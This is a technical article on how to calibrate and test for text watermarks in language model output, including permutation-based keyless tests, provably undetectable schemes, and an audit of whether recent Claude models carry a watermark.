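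Longer contexts repeat less often and brought the rates closer together. However, Fernandez and colleagues estimated that the context would have to be much longer than eight tokens to make the stated rates reliable, and a mark with so long a context is easy to break by editing. They made two changes to the detector instead:

1. They replaced the normal approximation with the exact binomial distribution, which matters most in short texts. With 20 tokens and γ = 0.25, a threshold of z = 3.09 should give a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the exact rate is 0.39%.
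2. They scored each combination of context and token only the first time it appeared. Twenty copies of a pair then count as one.

With both changes, the real and stated rates matched almost perfectly, except for a watermark that uses no context, where the real rate stayed slightly too high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already proposed the second change in their first paper. They also expected it to help detect real watermarks, because repeated phrases are usually predictable and carry little of the watermark.

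The follow-up study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues supports this. In short texts, a real false positive rate of 0.1% required a threshold near 4 instead of 3.09. In longer texts, the required threshold settled at about 3.09, but only if the detector skipped repeats. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that, with 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the real false positive rate of the z-test stayed above the stated rate, and attributed the gap to the normal approximation. The approximation can explain only part of the gap, because in the example of 128 green tokens, with the same settings, switching to the exact distribution raised the false positive rate by only about a fifth.

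Even when the detector skips repeats within a text, the choice of key can bias its scores. Fernandez and colleagues combined results from ten keys, but a provider may use one key on millions of texts. Under that key, common pairs such as "of the" have the same colour in every document. If many common pairs happen to be green, ordinary English will consistently score too high.

### Setting the threshold on unmarked text

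One remedy is to measure the null distribution instead of deriving it:

1. Collect texts that certainly lack the watermark and resemble those the detector will meet in length, language and subject.
2. Score them with the real key and the exact procedure that the detector will use.
3. For a 1% false positive rate, choose the threshold that 1% of them exceed.
4. Check the threshold on other unmarked texts that played no part in choosing it.

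Calibrating the threshold on a sample of unmarked texts doesn't require assuming independence, and it can reveal a key that happens to give unmarked text high scores. But it assumes that future unmarked texts will resemble the sample, and it requires a lot of text. Out of 3,000 texts, about 30 should exceed a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, and sampling error alone could put the real rate between about 0.6% and 1.4%. Setting a threshold for 3 false positives in 100,000 with the same relative precision would take a million texts.

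Li-Chen and Kim did something close to this for ChainMark. Their scheme uses a key to sort the vocabulary into groups (five in the main experiments) and arranges the groups in a cycle. At about half of the positions, the program forces the model to choose a token from the next group in the cycle. The detector counts how often neighbouring tokens follow the cycle. With five groups, this should happen a fifth of the time by chance.

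They scored 3,000 unmarked texts from three models at a threshold that should have given 1% false positives. The actual rate was 2.07%, or about 62 texts instead of the expected 30. They then measured the mean and standard deviation of the scores on unmarked text and set the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. This lowered the rate to 1.17%, or about 35 texts, which is within sampling error of the target. However, they appear to have set and checked the new threshold on the same texts, and they used only one key, so the rate on new texts could be higher.

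Four other corrections failed. Ignoring the 200 most common words, for example, raised the false positive rate to 5.18%. Recalibration at 1% also gives little information about much rarer errors. One unmarked text from a Llama model scored 7.83, and if scores followed a normal distribution, only about two texts in a quadrillion would score that high. For stricter targets, Li-Chen and Kim recommend reading the threshold directly from the ranked scores, as in step 3.

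The right threshold also depended on where the unmarked text came from. For a green-list watermark, a real false-positive rate of 1% required a threshold of 2.34 on text from a Mistral model, 2.62 for Qwen and 2.77 for Llama. A detector calibrated on Mistral's text would therefore flag too many unmarked texts from Llama. Using the highest threshold for all three models reduced the share of marked texts detected from 74.8% to 66.8%. All of this unmarked text came from language models. A provider would need to calibrate on human writing too, because the people most at risk from a false accusation are those who write their own text.

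### Comparing the real key with wrong keys

Another way to get a null distribution is to leave the text alone and change the key. The provider can do this for a single disputed passage, without any other unmarked text:

1. Fix the passage, the real key and the scoring rule before looking at any results.
2. Draw K new keys at random, in the same way as the real one.
3. Score the passage under every key.
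4. Count the wrong keys that score at least as high as the real key. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1) / (K + 1).

If the real key scores higher than each of 999 wrong keys, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. A p-value of 3 in 100,000 requires about 33,000 wrong keys, which is feasible because the detector only computes hashes and doesn't run the language model.

Comparing the real key with wrong keys accounts for repetition automatically. In the earlier example, the pair still appears 20 times when the text is scored with a wrong key, and about 15 wrong keys in 10,000 would give a score above 4. If the real key also scored just above 4, its p-value would be about 0.15%, instead of the 0.003% the formula would give. The test assumes only that, if no watermark influenced the text, the real key is one more random draw. The provider must therefore not have picked the key because it scored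 well, and a search over many keys or users needs a further correction. A low p-value shows that the words depend on the key, but a forger could also have created that dependence.

This protection is limited because the p-value is correct only on average over all the keys a provider might have drawn, and may be wrong for a provider that uses a single key. If that key happens to favour common English phrases, it will rank too high on many unwatermarked texts. Scoring a large sample of human writing under the real key would reveal the problem, so it makes sense to use both remedies.

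### Short and predictable texts

A correct false positive rate doesn't guarantee that the detector will find a real watermark. For a constant share of green tokens, the score grows with the square root of the text's length, so halving the surplus means that the detector needs four times as much text. With γ = 0.5, the formula gives these expected scores:

| Green tokens | Score at 200 tokens | Score at 800 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
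|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 3.96 | 7.92 | 204 |
| 57% | 1.98 | 3.96 | 816 |
| 52% | 0.57 | 1.13 | 10,000 |

Watermarked text contains a larger share of green tokens when the model has more plausible next tokens to choose from. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues set aside the quarter of their marked passages with the most predictable wording, they detected all 375 of the rest. The passages they missed were typically near-copies of human text that the model had memorised. On short answers to trivia questions, the follow-up study found average scores of 0.47 and 1.19 for two chat models under the original green-list scheme, compared with just below zero without a watermark. A low score on such text is therefore almost no evidence that the watermark is absent.

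According to Android Authority, Anthropic says that Claude's watermark has the same limits, in that confidence grows with text length and factual passages and code carry less of the mark. If Claude only proofreads someone's text, only the corrections carry the mark. In a 200-token essay with 20 corrected tokens, a green-list mark as strong as the one in the table's first row would add fewer than three green tokens and raise the expected score by about 0.4.

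Nemecek and colleagues measured the effect for SynthID-Text by running Google's public code on Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They generated watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 500 open-ended questions, and set a separate threshold for each text length so that 1% of the unwatermarked answers scored above it. They repeated this with ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems.

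On prose, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the detector found 39% of marked texts at 200 tokens for both models. At 400 tokens it found 59% for Gemma and 56% for Llama. A flagged 200-token text therefore has a likelihood ratio of 39, which is useful evidence that it is marked. An unflagged text of that length has a ratio of 0.62, which barely changes the odds. These figures are approximate because only a few unmarked answers determine the threshold.

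The detector's AUC on code was 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama, barely better than guessing. Marked and unmarked runs started from the same random seed and produced identical programs 25% to 31% of the time, so the watermark had no effect to detect in those cases. The programs were also short, with fewer than 1% of Gemma's reaching 200 tokens.

### Evidence about a method and about a product

These results describe a method, and Nemecek and colleagues warn against treating them as measurements of Gemini or Claude. A provider chooses how strong to make the watermark, how to manage keys, where to set the threshold and whether to switch the watermark off in predictable passages. Outsiders can't inspect these choices, any of which can change the error rates.

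The choice of detector alone may make a large difference. Nemecek and colleagues used the plain average of the scores. Omidi and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's result with a Bayesian detector, which estimates the probability that a text is marked. That detector found 85% of marked 400-token texts from an earlier Gemma model at the same 1% false positive rate. The models and prompts also differed, so the detector may not explain the whole gap between 85% and 59%. Still, someone who knows only that a product uses SynthID-Text can't tell which figure is closer to that product's performance.

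Mixed authorship adds to the uncertainty, because a stated false positive rate applies only to text with no watermark, and many real documents are human drafts that a model has edited. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such text. Google's public detector can at least return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "not watermarked".

Nemecek and colleagues report that, as of early September 2026, no provider had disclosed how it calibrated a deployed text watermark detector or reported error rates at the scale of its user base. On its marking help page, Anthropic promises more detailed technical guidance but gives no date. Error rates matter more at large scale, a concern OpenAI raised in 2024 when it explained why it had not released its own text watermark. At an actual false positive rate of 1%, ten million checks of unmarked text would produce 100,000 false accusations,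 compared with about 300 at a rate of 3 in 100,000. Unless a provider publishes its rate, a person accused because of its detector can't work out how reliable the result is.

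## Testing for a watermark without the key

Without the key, outsiders can't compute any of these scores, so they have to rely on presence tests. The result of a presence test applies to the model as a whole and doesn't settle whether the model wrote a particular essay. (Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, propose a keyless method for individual texts, which uses a second model to judge how closely a text matches watermarked output.)

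Gloaguen and colleagues designed tests for three families of watermark. The fruit experiment tests for the Red-Green family, which includes the green-list scheme and, for this test, SynthID-Text.

### The grid of prefixes and contexts

In the fruit experiment, the model repeats a sentence such as "I bought 3333" and adds its choice, so the digits come directly before the fruit and, if there are enough of them, fill the watermark's context. The test has seven steps:

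1. Try different lists of fruits until the model doesn't always choose the same one. The most common choice becomes the target word.
2. Combine ten prefixes, each with a different verb, with nine contexts, each with a different digit. This gives a grid of 90 cells. Collect 100 valid answers for each.
3. In each cell, convert the target word's share of the answers, p, into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). A share of 50% becomes 0 and a share of 88% becomes about 2.
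4. From each logit, subtract the median of its row, which contains the nine cells with the same prefix.
5. Estimate the noise. Compute the variance across contexts in each row, take the median of the ten variances, and call its square root σ.
6. Flag a cell red if its value is below −1.96σ and green if it is above 1.96σ.
7. For each context, count the red flags and the green flags in its column and keep the larger count. The test statistic S is the largest of these nine counts minus the smallest.

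S can range from 0 to 10. It is 10 if some context has flags of one colour for every prefix and another context has no flags at all. The table compares how different influences on the model's choice would affect S.

| Influence on the choice | When the prefix changes | When the context changes | Effect on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general taste for plums | Stays the same | Stays the same | None |
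| A taste that depends on the verb | Changes | Stays the same | None |
| Random noise | Changes | Changes | Small |
| A watermark | Stays the same | Changes | Large |
| A taste that depends on the digit | Stays the same | Changes | Large |

S is large when the model's preference changes with the context in the same way for every prefix. The last row of the table remains a problem, because Desyatirikov's unwatermarked model showed such a preference under a differently worded prompt.

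The watermark's effect on a cell depends on the colours of all four fruits. In the simplified model that Gloaguen and colleagues use, the target's logit rises if it is the only green fruit, falls if it is red and at least one other fruit is green, and otherwise does not change. In the earlier example of four equally likely fruits and a boost of 2, the target's share would fall from 25% to about 10% if one of the other fruits were green instead of the target.

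If half the vocabulary is green and colours are independent, each digit raises the target with probability 1/16, lowers it with probability 7/16 and leaves it unchanged with probability 1/2. About four of the nine digits should therefore lower it. The chance that all nine have the same effect, leaving the test nothing to detect, is only about 1 in 400.

### Shuffling the grid

Noise alone will produce a few flags, sometimes two or three in the same column. No simple formula gives the null distribution of S, so Gloaguen and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the 90 logits across the grid, recompute S, and repeat this 10,000 times. They estimate the p-value as the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as in the real grid. To be cautious, they report the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for that share.

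Shuffling is justified because, without a watermark, it shouldn't matter which logit sits in which cell. More precisely, the cells must be exchangeable, meaning that rearranging the grid's entries doesn't change their joint probability. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) explains that, under this condition, the exact p-value is 5% or lower at most 5% of the time, and the same holds for any other threshold. The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed.

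*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats a permutation test as a test of exchangeability itself. A low p-value is therefore evidence that the cells were not exchangeable, and a watermark is only one possible reason.

The fruit test assumes that an unmarked language model's logits are a constant plus independent noise, which makes all 90 cells exchangeable. But real models may choose differently after "I ate" than after "I sold". The cells in a row would then resemble one another, and shuffling the whole grid would produce arrangements that the model would hardly ever generate. Medical studies that measure one person several times or include relatives have the same problem. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) recommends using only the rearrangements that preserve this structure. For the fruit grid, that means shuffling the nine contexts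 separately within each row, as Desyatirikov does in a later version of the test.

A small grid shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose there are three prefixes and three contexts, and each row has one flag:

| | 3333 | 5555 | 7777 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I bought" | | red | |
| "I ate" | | red | |
| "I sold" | | red | |

All three flags are in one column, so S is 3. For simplicity, each flag here moves with its cell, although the real test recomputes the flags after every shuffle.

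- Shuffling within rows, each flag can land in any of three columns, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements. Three of them put all the flags in one column, so the p-value is 3/27, or 1/9 (11%).
- Shuffling all nine cells, there are 84 ways to place three flags. Again, three of them fill a column, so the p-value is 3/84, or 1/28 (3.6%).

With the same data and the usual 5% threshold, an investigator who shuffles all the cells reports a watermark, but one who shuffles within rows doesn't.

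Which shuffle is valid depends on how an unmarked model behaves. If each verb has one odd digit, chosen by chance, then every grid has exactly one flag per row, and the flags line up one time in nine. Shuffling all the cells makes this alignment look about three times rarer than it is, because it also counts grids with two or three flags in the same row. If all nine cells are exchangeable, both methods are valid. Shuffling within rows is therefore safer, but with one flag per row, even perfect alignment can't bring the p-value below 1/9.

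The full grid has far more arrangements. If each of the ten rows had one flag and all ten were in the same column, shuffling within rows would reproduce that alignment about once in 387 million attempts. So the choice of shuffle rarely matters for a strong watermark on a full grid, but it can change the test's result when only some of the rows line up.

However, some restrictions on the shuffles that seem sensible may not give a valid test. The usual proof of validity requires the set of shuffles to be closed, meaning that doing any two in succession gives another shuffle in the set. Shuffling within rows meets this condition, but allowing a cell to move by at most two columns doesn't, because two such moves could take it four columns away. *Monte Carlo testing* (2026) warns that tests with restrictions of this kind, which are common in genetics and ecology, may lose validity. No shuffle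 of contexts, within rows or across the grid, can distinguish a watermark from a model's own tendency to choose certain fruits after certain digits.

The result also depends on how σ is estimated. Desyatirikov noticed that the code released with the test measures variation down the columns, while the published formula measures it along the rows. Variation along a row includes part of the watermark's own effect, which raises the threshold for detection. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model watermarked with SynthID-Text, S was 10 with the code's estimate and 5 with the formula's. Both versions detected the watermark, with p-values of 0.0005 and 0.0047 respectively, but only one might have detected a weaker watermark.

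### Repeated answers and remembered contexts

Fixed-sampling watermarks keep the model's probabilities but replace its random draws with values from a key, which is a long list of random values. For each answer, the program picks a random starting point in the list and uses the values in order, so the same prompt and starting point always give the same text. A key with k starting points can therefore produce at most k different answers to one prompt.

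The companion test for this family counts repeats. If n answers come from k equally likely starting points, the expected number of distinct answers is

R(n) = k (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ).

Gloaguen and colleagues collected 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long. The formula predicts about 251 distinct texts for k = 256 and about 791 for k = 2,048. An unmarked model should produce close to 1,000. They used a standard rank test to compare the observed curve with the one expected from an unmarked model.

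This test treats output that stays the same when it should vary as evidence of a watermark, so it depends on the unmarked model's output being varied enough. Claude 3's output was not, and the test needed longer answers from it, of 75 tokens. A provider can also weaken the test by switching the watermark off for a few tokens at random, because a single unmarked token can make two otherwise identical texts diverge. With 5% of tokens unmarked, only about 8% of 50-token texts would contain no unmarked token, and at k = 2,048 the p-value rose to 0.65.

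Cache-augmented watermarks remember the contexts they have already marked. When one recurs, the program samples from the model's true probabilities, which helps preserve word frequencies but also exposes the difference between marked and unmarked choices. The second companion test has three steps:

1. Ask the model to choose between two fruits and to write a long random string before its answer. Discard this first answer, which puts the string in the cache.
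2. Repeat the prompt 75 times. The context is now familiar, so the answers follow the model's true probabilities.
3. Ask 75 more times, clearing the cache before each query by waiting or by switching accounts. The watermark now affects every answer.

Fisher's exact test then compares the two shares, which should differ only by chance if there is no watermark. Under one scheme of this kind, DiPmark with a strength of 0.3, a fruit that the model picks 50% of the time in a familiar context would be picked either 20% or 80% of the time in a fresh one.

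The number of digits is critical when the fruit test is used on SynthID-Text, because the watermark combines a context-dependent preference with a cache. Suppose the context is four tokens long and each digit is one token. After "3333", the context is new, so the program marks the fruit. After "33333", the last four tokens are the same as the four ending one position earlier, so the program leaves the fruit unmarked. In Desyatirikov's experiment, adding the fifth digit reduced S from 10 to 0. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) say in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* that the test works on SynthID-Text if the investigator first estimates the context length correctly.

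Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, tried to detect several families of watermark with one method. In one version, the model writes an irrelevant string such as "abcd" and then names a populous country. Changing the string should change which tokens the watermark makes more likely, and the resulting shift in the answers should be similar for similar questions. On a small Qwen model, the average similarity of these shifts was 0.02 without a watermark and between 0.37 and 0.88 with six context-based watermarks. That version missed fixed-sampling watermarks, so they wrote a second prompt for those. They also expected unmarked models to score slightly above zero, because even an irrelevant string can influence an answer.

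### Results on models of known status

Gloaguen and colleagues ran their three tests on seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, with and without watermarks. They repeated each experiment 100 times, using five different keys for the Red-Green schemes, and reported the median p-value. The ranges in the table cover all seven models.

| Test | Queries | Estimated cost | Median p, no watermark | Median p, matching watermark |
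|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Green | About 9,000 | $2.70 | 0.149 to 1.000 | 0.000 to 0.179 |
| Fixed-sampling | 1,000 | $0.28 | 0.525 to 0.994 | At most 0.004 |
| Cache-augmented | 150 | $0.10 | 0.504 to 0.734 | At most 0.018 |

The costs use GPT-4o's prices from November 2024. (The published figure for the Red-Green test is $2.43, but it assumes nine prefixes instead of ten.)

The Red-Green test still detected the watermark despite two attempts to hide it. Median p-values stayed below 0.0001 when the program chose at random among three keys for each answer, because the average of three preferences still depends on the context. The test also worked when the program switched the watermark off for every second query.

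The test can still miss the watermark in many runs when the median p-value is low. With a weaker green-list watermark on Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), the median p-value was 0.014, but only 54% of runs had a p-value below 0.05. On Qwen2, the test missed the watermark in every run for two of the eight Red-Green settings. The published detection rates for Yi 1.5 can't all be right, because in three settings they are 0% at the 5% level but 100% at the stricter 1% level.

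At the 5% level, the Red-Green test flagged none of the seven unmarked models in more than 5% of runs. However, repeating the test on the same model measures only the noise in its answers, not how common it is for unmarked models to have preferences that depend on the digit. Even if none of the seven had such preferences, the true share among similar models could be as high as about 35% (the 95% upper limit).

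### What a negative result rules out

In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues also ran their tests on three commercial models, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The Red-Green test gave p-values of 0.998, 0.638 and 0.683. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, for the cache test on Claude 3. They concluded only that they couldn't establish the presence of a watermark. Jovanović and colleagues later queried Gemini 1.5 through Google's API and found no reliable evidence of a watermark. This was consistent with Google's statement that only text from the Gemini app and website was watermarked. All of these models are now old, and the results don't apply to their watermarked successors.

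How much a negative result should lower the odds of a watermark depends on the test's power. The likelihood ratio is

(1 − power) / (1 − false positive rate).

For the weaker watermark on Llama 2, this ratio is 0.46 / 0.95, or about 0.48, so one negative result would roughly halve the odds that the model is watermarked. A test with 99% power and the same false positive rate would divide the odds by 95. If the power equals the false positive rate, the ratio is 1 and a negative result doesn't change the odds.

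Nobody outside the company knows the Red-Green test's statistical power on a commercial model. The test can detect a watermark only if the choice of fruit is uncertain, the digits cover the whole context, the key or small set of keys stays the same, and the watermark is active when the model picks the fruit. If any of these conditions fails, the test can miss a working watermark. Desyatirikov ran into this problem in 2026, when the published test repeatedly detected nothing on a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked.

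More queries don't always make a watermark detectable. Desyatirikov varied the number of tournament rounds in SynthID-Text on the small Qwen model. With two rounds, ten answers per cell were enough to detect the watermark in all thirty simulated trials. With one round, the test detected it in 7% of trials at 100 answers per cell and in 13% at 1,000. The test flags a watermark only if its effect exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much the logits vary between prefixes. Extra answers give a more precise estimate of that variation but don't reduce it, so a watermark with a smaller effect than the threshold remains undetected.

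### Watermarks that no efficient test can find

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, showed that no practical presence test, current or future, can detect some watermarks. They call a watermark undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the marked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in λ, a security setting that the provider chooses. The algorithm may choose any prompts, adapt them to earlier answers and query the original model for comparison, which users of a commercial product cannot do.

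Their construction treats text as a string of bits and works as follows:

1. The program samples the beginning of the answer without a watermark. For each bit, it adds −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to that bit. The running total measures how much chance has gone into the text so far.
2. When the total reaches λ, the text written up to that point becomes a seed.
3. For each later bit, a function with a secret key turns the seed and the bit's position into a number u between 0 and 1. The program writes 1 if u is at most p, the model's own probability of a 1, and writes 0 otherwise.

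To anyone without the key, u looks like an ordinary random number, so each bit is 1 with probability p, as in the original model. The key holder can recompute u and check whether the bits agree with it more often than chance allows. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The fruit test repeats the same context until the watermark's bias shows. Against this scheme, an investigator would need the same seed to recur, and with λ = 128, any particular seed has a probability of at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. Making the answer predictable doesn't help, because the watermark then never switches on. Choosing among four equally likely fruits adds only two bits to the total, and copying out "I bought 3333" adds almost nothing.

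Christ and colleagues also proved that an undetectable watermark must leave predictable text unmarked. If a scheme often marks answers that contain at most t bits of randomness, those answers recur often enough for someone to measure their frequencies and detect the watermark. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with t, so the test is easy for two bits but infeasible for 128. With unlimited computing power, someone could detect even an undetectable watermark by collecting a moderate number of answers and trying every possible key.

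A scheme can preserve the model's word frequencies on average and still be detectable. Liu and colleagues point out that this average is taken over all possible keys, but a provider uses one particular key, and with that key the same context keeps giving the same preference. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) lists the green-list scheme and fixed sampling among those that fail the stricter definition.

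If a watermark is undetectable, any efficient test without the key has power almost equal to its false positive rate, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 1. No collection of such tests can therefore show that a model has no watermark. A positive result can still be evidence of a watermark, depending on how well the test's controls rule out other explanations.

For now, this limit comes mainly from theory. Gloaguen and colleagues considered the original construction impractical, mostly because it generates text slowly, and tried a simpler scheme that switches the watermark on only after a sufficiently unpredictable run of tokens. Raising the required unpredictability weakened both their keyless test and the owner's detector, but the keyless test weakened faster. A later design also promises undetectability, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based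 Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* that its only practical version falls short of that guarantee at realistic sizes.

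## What an audit of Claude's watermark shows about attribution

When Gloaguen and colleagues tried their tests on commercial models, no provider had said that the models they queried were watermarked, so the negative results could have been correct. Desyatirikov had a better test case because Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would carry a version of SynthID-Text, and released Claude Fable 5.1 at the end of that month. Desyatirikov queried Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API between 6 and 13 September. He used two older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as controls because Anthropic's support page listed no text watermark for either at the time.

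The Red-Green test checks for a shift in word choice that depends on the context and stays the same across prefixes. The audit eventually found such a shift on Fable. Most of the work went into determining whether the watermark caused it, which is still uncertain.

### Ten configurations without a detection

The test detected no watermark in its first ten configurations on Fable, several of which checked a possible reason for the failure. Runs of up to 24 digits were used in case the watermark depended on a long context. Nonsense words such as "mivo dast rulk pheng" replaced the digits in case the watermark ignored numbers. In two configurations, Fable first had to write a paragraph about bicycle gears, in case the watermark was active only in longer answers. One of these was uninformative because Fable chose "pears" in 612 of 628 answers. In the other nine, S never exceeded 2.

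Small samples don't easily explain this. Fable gave at most 13 answers per cell, compared with 100 in the original study, but three per cell were enough to detect SynthID-Text on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in all thirty simulated trials. Fable's choices were also more uncertain than that model's, which should have given a watermark more opportunity to affect them. However, the Qwen result shows only that the test works on the public version of SynthID-Text, and Anthropic has not published the details of its own version.

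### Repeated-context masking

SynthID-Text keeps a history of contexts and normally leaves a token unmarked if its context has already occurred, a rule called repeated-context masking. This is why adding a fifth digit kept the fruit test from detecting the watermark. According to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), omitting the rule strengthens the watermark but somewhat lowers text quality.

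The developer must decide whether to include the prompt in the history. The public version starts with an empty history, so a context that the model copies from the prompt counts as new. Desyatirikov built a variant that first fills the history with the prompt's contexts. This change takes about one line of code and leaves the keys and the sampling rule unchanged. A provider could reasonably do the same to avoid marking text that the model copies from the user.

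This choice prevents the fruit test from detecting the watermark. The prompt contains the sentence the model has to repeat, including "3333". By the time the model has copied those digits and has to name a fruit, their context is already in the history, so the program leaves the fruit unmarked. On the small Qwen model, S was 9 with the public version of the watermark, 1 with the variant, and 1 with no watermark.

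The variant still marks other text, but collecting more answers to the same prompts would never reveal the watermark. A negative result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 against a watermark of this kind. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's watermark treats prompts this way. The experiment shows only that the test can miss a working watermark, but that is enough to keep the ten negative results from counting against Anthropic's statement.

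### Two redesigns that responded to something else

In case the problem was that the digits appeared in the prompt, the first redesign described them instead. The prompt asked for "the number made of" so many copies of a digit, so the run of digits first appeared in the model's own answer. On the small Qwen model, this detected both versions of the watermark, with S = 8 each time, but it also gave a false positive without a watermark, with S = 6 and a p-value of 0.0007. Naming the digit had created a native preference, meaning one that the model has without any watermark. Three of the digits changed the model's favourite fruit, and the average choice varied twelve times as much between digits as under the original wording. Using the noise estimate from the published formula removed the false positive, but the test then missed both watermarks.

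The second redesign used the masking rule. The model had to write two lines, each with a number and a fruit. In one condition both lines used the same digit, and in the other the first line used a different digit. When the digits match, the context on the second line has already occurred, so the program leaves the fruit there unmarked. When they differ, the context is new and the watermark affects the choice of fruit. The test compares the fruits on the second line between the two conditions.

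On Qwen, the test worked as intended, detecting both versions of the watermark and giving a p-value of 0.30 when there was no watermark. But on Claude, it gave a p-value of 0.001 for both Fable and Haiku, even though Haiku was not watermarked.

The cause was how Claude planned its answer. Fable chose bananas on the first line in 42% of answers when the prompt required the same digit twice, and in 13% when it required different digits. No context had repeated by that point, so masking could not have caused this difference. Neither Claude model ever used the same fruit twice, so the difference carried over to the second line. Some of the second-line difference remained even among answers with the same first fruit.

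The paper's conclusion describes both redesigns as correct on every local model, but its results show that describing the digit failed on the unmarked Qwen model. Only the two-line test passed on Qwen and then failed on Claude. The two-line test's failure is the more worrying of the two, because an investigator who had tested only Qwen and Fable would have reported a watermark, with Qwen as a clean control.

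### A forty-digit number

In the final design, the prompt contained a forty-digit number with a space after each digit and an instruction to write it without spaces. The compact number therefore first appeared in the answer, and the prompt didn't single out any digit. The nine contexts differed only in the last digit, which left little difference in meaning for the model to respond to. The four words were plums, limes, dates and kiwis.

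Desyatirikov wrote down a plan before collecting the data, though without an outside timestamp. The main score was S, with contexts shuffled separately within each prefix and the noise estimated as in the released code. To count as a detection, the result had to meet four conditions:

1. The p-value for Fable is below 0.01.
2. The p-value for Haiku, queried on the same day, is above 0.05.
3. The choices are varied enough to be informative.
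4. Refusals are not concentrated in particular contexts.

Sonnet 5 was added later as a second control. Fable's S was 4, with a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can give. Both controls had S = 1 and a p-value of 1.00. Fable's choices showed a large shift with the last digit. It chose kiwis in 68% of answers when the digit was 1, 72% when it was 2, and about 20% when it was 3 or 5.

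S counts flagged cells, so a small change in one or two of them can alter the result. Desyatirikov therefore also measured the size of the shift directly, by taking the share of answers that name the model's favourite fruit, subtracting the typical share for that prefix, and averaging over prefixes for each final digit. The range of the nine averages (highest minus lowest) was 0.57 on Fable, 0.07 on Haiku and 0.12 on Sonnet 5.

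With the noise estimate from the published formula, S was still 4 but the p-value rose to 0.055. The code's estimate is small when the cells in each column agree. Shuffling breaks up that agreement, which raises the estimate, so shuffled grids get fewer flags and an S of 4 looks rarer. The formula's estimate doesn't change when contexts move within a row. Neither p-value is a mistake, but seeing only one would mislead a reader about how firm the result is. The plan specified the code's estimate in advance, so it wasn't chosen afterwards for its low p-value.

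### Refusals that depend on the context

The result failed the fourth condition, so the verdict under the plan was "inconclusive". Anthropic's safety classifier refused 44% of the requests to Fable, and first-round refusals ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit.

Missing answers can create an apparent shift even when the model's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose a model picks kiwis half the time after every digit, and a filter blocks 40 of every 100 answers. If the last digit is 3 and all 40 blocked answers name kiwis, only 10 of the remaining 60 do, or 17%. If the last digit is 1 and none of the blocked answers name kiwis, 50 of the remaining 60 do, or 83%. The range would be 0.67, larger than Fable's.

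Desyatirikov found almost no correlation between a cell's refusal rate and its share of kiwis (−0.03). This is weak evidence that refusals didn't distort the shares, because the filter in the example blocks the same number of answers everywhere and still distorts them. Stronger evidence comes from the 73 cells with refusal rates below 30%, where the shares still had a range of 0.55. A filter that removes at most 30% of answers can separate two equal shares by at most 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, so refusals alone are unlikely to produce a range that wide.

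The filter also seems to act on the prompt, before any fruit is generated. When the prompt gave the same number without spaces, none of the 2,304 requests were refused, although the expected answers were the same. These checks make selection by the filter unlikely, but they came after the data, so Desyatirikov rightly did not use them to overturn the planned verdict.

### An unmarked model with an equally large shift

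A later experiment also weakened the case for a watermark. Desyatirikov ran the final design on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and checked that every answer contained the correct number. The public watermark and the variant that retains the prompt both gave a range of 0.86, so the final design could detect a watermark that the original test misses. Without a watermark, the range was 0.59, slightly more than Fable's 0.57.

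The unmarked model's preference grew with the length of the number, from 0.36 with four digits to 0.41 with eight and 0.59 with forty. It nearly vanished, at 0.10, when the prompt contained the compact number. Fable's shift had disappeared in the same way, with a range of 0.10, and this had looked like a sign of masking, but an unmarked model can evidently produce the same contrast.

Five simulated samples from the unmarked Qwen model, each with fifty answers per cell, all gave a significant result. Their S values were between 3 and 6, compared with 7 to 9 for the marked versions, so Fable's S of 4 falls in the unmarked range. The five samples came from a single model and count as little more than one independent case, but one is enough to show that a p-value of 0.0005 isn't the chance of a false alarm. The p-value measures how rarely shuffled grids line up, and an unmarked model's preferences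 may not behave like shuffled grids.

Fable could have had a large native preference, even though results from its two unmarked sibling models had seemed to rule this out. Those results showed only that not every Claude model has one.

### Sonnet 5 before and after marking

By early November, Anthropic's support page listed text watermarks for Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as well. On 8 November, again following a plan written beforehand, Desyatirikov sent both models the September prompts and added two newer models that had carried the watermark since release.

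| Model | Month | Listed as marked | S | p-value of S | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.57 |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 4 | 0.016 | 0.47 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
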